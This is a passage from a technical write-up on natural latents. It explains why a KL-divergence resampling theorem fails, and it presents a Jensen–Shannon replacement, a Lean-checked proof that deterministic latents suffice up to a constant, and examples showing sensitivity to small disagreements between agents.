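This example has some outcomes with zero probability, which the theorem ruled out, but the errors are continuous in the probabilities, so giving every outcome a tiny positive probability barely changes the errors. Requiring mediation would not make the theorem true either, since the mediation error in this example is already zero before resampling. After resampling, the mediation error equals the new redundancy error, because Λ and X₂ are then independent draws from the same distribution given X₁.

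### Why the counterexamples looked like numerical error

Wentworth and Lorell had tested the theorem numerically by searching over distributions. The largest ratio they found between the new error and the sum of the two old errors was about 4. They took this as a sign that the bound could be improved from 9ε to about 4ε.

They had also found apparent counterexamples, with almost all the probability on one outcome, and dismissed them as numerical error. Gillen and Harwood at first dismissed theirs too. One of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before reconsidering, partly because both had checked the proof and felt sure of every step. Their suspicion was reasonable, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ to 1.

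They settled the question by switching to SymPy, a Python library that can calculate to any chosen precision. Their first confirmed counterexample had a new error more than ten times the larger of the old ones, only just above the claimed factor of nine. Lorell then modified it, using probabilities of about 10⁻⁹⁰, and found that the ratio grows without limit as another parameter increases. So no larger constant could replace nine. (SymPy itself occasionally lost precision without warning, and Gillen and Harwood later moved to Mathematica.)

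Testing a tighter bound would have exposed the problem using ordinary arithmetic. If the two old errors are ε₁ and ε₂, the geometric argument gives a bound of (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², which becomes 9ε when both errors are replaced with their maximum, ε. In the two-bit example ε₂ is zero, so the new error should be at most 4ε₁. It exceeds 4ε₁ once m is below about 2 × 10⁻⁵, but doesn't exceed 9ε₁ until m is below 2 × 10⁻¹¹. It is therefore worth testing a bound numerically in the form it had before its constants were simplified.

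Another warning sign was that the assumptions bound averages under P, while KL(Q||R) is an average under Q.

### What is still true in KL

If the average stays under P, refactoring twice is harmless. Lorell proved in the same comments that

KL(P||R) ≤ KL(P||Q) + KL(P||S).

We get R by refactoring P through X₁ and then refactoring the result through X₂. The total error is at most the sum of the errors from refactoring P through X₁ and P through X₂ separately.

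The proof starts by inserting S between P and R. The ratio S/R equals S[Λ|X₂]/R[Λ|X₂], which depends only on X₂ and Λ, and P and S give those two variables the same joint distribution. The cross term is therefore zero, and

KL(P||R) = KL(P||S) + KL(S||R).

It remains to show that KL(S||R) ≤ KL(P||Q). This uses the log-sum inequality, which states that for non-negative numbers aᵢ and bᵢ,

Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ) ≥ (Σ aᵢ) log(Σ aᵢ / Σ bᵢ).

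Fix X₂ and Λ, and let i run over the values of X₁. Take aᵢ = P[X₁|X₂] P[Λ|X] and bᵢ = P[X₁|X₂] P[Λ|X₁]. Then the aᵢ sum to S[Λ|X₂] and the bᵢ sum to R[Λ|X₂]. Summing both sides over Λ and averaging over X₂ gives KL(P||Q) on the left and KL(S||R) on the right.

In the two-bit example, KL(P||R) is about 1.19m, below the bound of 1.39m, while KL(Q||R) divided by m grows without limit. Lorell had hoped that a similar inequality, with some constant factor, would hold for any pair of diagrams, but numerical counterexamples ruled this out. Numerical tests still supported a version for one redundancy condition followed by mediation.

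The resampling theorem itself can also be saved in KL if rare combinations of observables are excluded. R[Λ|X₂] is an average of P[Λ|X₁] over the values of X₁, weighted by P[X₁|X₂]. If every possible value of X₁ has probability at least c given X₂, then R is at least c times Q at every outcome. The density ratio Q/R is therefore at most 1/c, and the usual conversion from Hellinger distance gives

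KL(Q||R) ≤ 9(2 + log(1/c)) ε.

With c = 0.01, the factor is 59 instead of 9. In the two-bit example, c is about m, so some dependence on log(1/c) is unavoidable.

### The theorem in Jensen–Shannon divergence

On 31 October 2025, about two weeks after learning of the mistake, Lorell published a valid theorem that measures every error with Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) instead of KL. Let ε₁ = JS(P,Q), ε₂ = JS(P,S) and ε_med = JS(P,M). After resampling from X₁:

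- the redundancy error for X₁ is zero;
- the redundancy error for X₂ is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²;
- the mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)².

All three are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the original errors are 0.01 each, the bounds on the second and third are 0.09, again nine times each original error.

The bound for X₂ uses the same route as before, from Q to P to S to R. Since √JS is a metric,

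√JS(Q,R) ≤ √JS(Q,P) + √JS(P,S) + √JS(S,R).

The first two terms are √ε₁ and √ε₂. JS is jointly convex, so averaging over X₁ cannot increase it. Therefore JS(S,R) is at most JS(P,Q) = ε₁, which gives the second √ε₁.

For mediation, the route goes from Q to P, then to M, and finally to the distribution that makes X₁ and X₂ independent given the resampled latent. This last distribution differs from M only in how X₂ depends on Λ. By the data processing inequality, the distance between them is at most √JS(S,R), which is at most √ε₁.

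The proof never converts back to KL, so it does not require density ratios. In the two-bit example, JS(P,Q) is 0.43m. The theorem bounds the new error by 1.73m, and the actual error is about 0.39m. The outcome that made the KL version fail adds little to the error here, because JS compares Q with the midpoint of Q and R, and Q is never more than twice the midpoint.

The theorem still applies if the original errors are bounded in KL. KL errors of at most ε imply JS errors of at most ε/2, so both new errors are at most 4.5ε in JS.

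### Whether JS measures the right thing

Lorell was unsure whether the whole theory should switch to JS, and called JS "somewhat ad-hoc" compared with KL. JS has a natural meaning as a mutual information, but the theory was built to bound entropies, and a small JS error does not bound them.

Suppose Alice's latent consists of a million fair bits. Bob's latent determines all of them except in one case in 100,000, when it indicates only that it contains no information about them. The entropy of Alice's latent given Bob's is then 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. Wentworth and Lorell use a diagram to express the condition that one variable determines another, and the diagram's KL error equals this entropy. The diagram's JS error is at most 0.000007 nats, and could not exceed 0.69 nats even if Bob's latent contained no information about Alice's.

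Which measure is better depends on what the translation is for. The figure 0.000007 is more informative about how often Alice and Bob misunderstand each other, but it greatly understates the error for someone who has to send the missing bits or who wants to add errors over many variables with the chain rule.

Before settling on JS, Lorell considered repairing the proof by instead summing over the latent inside the KL divergence and counting only errors in predicting X. This fails for redundancy because P, Q and S all have the same distribution over X, so every redundancy error would be zero. A commenter also pointed out that it could hide large mediation errors, which matter when an agent updates on the latent and then makes predictions.

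### From stochastic to deterministic latents

The two-bit example is a counterexample to resampling, so the larger claim remained unproved. The example does not refute that claim, because its original latent, a copy of X₂, is already deterministic, with errors of 0, 0 and 1.39m.

In their larger proof, Wentworth and Lorell used resampling to make one redundancy condition exact. They then looked for a latent whose remaining errors could not all be reduced at once, and merged its values until it was a deterministic function of one observable. These later steps had to start from bounded errors, but the proof lacked a bound on the errors after resampling. When Wentworth and Lorell released their paper on natural latents in September 2025, they wrote that they could use deterministic latents throughout without losing generality. They later added that the proof of this claim had a fatal flaw. The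 paper's translation theorems do not depend on that proof.

Harwood and Gillen's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* gives evidence for the larger claim. They compared the smallest possible sum of the three errors for deterministic latents with that for stochastic latents. For two binary observables, the largest ratio they found was about 1.82. Searches over observables with three values each reached about 1.79, but the optimiser often got stuck in these searches, so they could have missed larger ratios.

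They also looked for a proof based on simple deterministic latents. A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information I(X₁;X₂). The only error for a copy of X₁ is H(X₁|X₂), and for a copy of X₂ it is H(X₂|X₁). So the best deterministic latent has an error no larger than the smallest of these three numbers. If every stochastic latent had an error of at least a fixed fraction of that number, the claim would follow.

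A commenter showed that this cannot work in general. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k and are otherwise independent. The first k bits are an exact natural latent, but the mutual information and both conditional entropies are each k bits.

Lorell finally proved the claim for KL divergence in August 2026. The proof came out of about a month of experiments with language models and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most C = 1771 times that of any stochastic latent.

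Because the computer checks the reasoning, a human reader only needs to check the theorem's statement. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean before Lorell's proof appeared, and later derived that version from Lorell's proof. This makes it unlikely that the computer checked a subtly different theorem from the one intended.

Others soon reduced the constant C, first to 698 and then to 96. A Lean proof shows that C must be at least 1.948, which is higher than the 1.82 from the earlier searches. Lorell expects the true value to be around 2. Another Lean proof covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

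The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, and it would be false if it also required the mediation error not to rise. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. A stochastic latent reveals X₁ with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy errors total 0.003 nats, and its mediation error is 1% below that of a constant latent. A deterministic latent whose mediation error is no higher than the stochastic latent's therefore cannot be constant, and any non-constant deterministic latent has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.33 nats, a hundred times as much. Revealing X₁ less often makes this ratio as large as we like. If the mediation error may rise by 1%, a constant latent is enough.

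### When the agents' predictions differ slightly

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* showed in 2024 that a small KL divergence between their predictions cannot safely replace exact agreement.

In its example, each observable consists of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and Bob is almost certain that the two are independent. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, or 35 nats, in either direction, because it would take about 50 bits of evidence to bring either of them around to the other's view.

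X₁ is a natural latent for Alice, and an empty latent is natural for Bob. Both latents have errors of less than a billionth of a nat, yet X₁ contains a million bits of information and the empty latent contains none. More generally, the information gap can grow exponentially with the KL divergence while both latents become more accurate. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their theorems are not always robust when agreement on the observables is only approximate.

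By contrast, the JS for the same disagreement is almost at its maximum of 0.69 nats, because one could almost certainly tell from a single sample of X₁ and X₂ whether they are copies. A theorem that required a small JS between the agents' predictions would therefore exclude this example.

Resampling partly fixes this. If each agent builds a latent by resampling each observable from the other, the two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about X. But given any value of the latent, the agents' predictions about X differ by only about 100 bits on average. The post also proves a general bound for latents built this way, but the bound grows with the number of observables.
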